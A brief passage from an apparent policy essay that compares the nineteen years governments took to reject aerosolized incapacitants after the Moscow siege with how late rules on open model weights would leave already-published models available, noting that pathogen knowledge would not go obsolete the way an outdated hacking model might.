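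Governments had time to close exceptions to the weapons prohibitions. They took nineteen years after the Moscow siege to reject aerosolized incapacitants, and armies could still give up the weapon at that point. A rule on model weights that arrived nineteen years late would apply only to new models, and everything developers had already published would remain available. Some of it would matter less by then. An attack on an old version of Firefox stops working once people install the update, and better defenses could make an old hacking model nearly harmless, but knowledge of how to make a pathogen would not become obsolete so easily.
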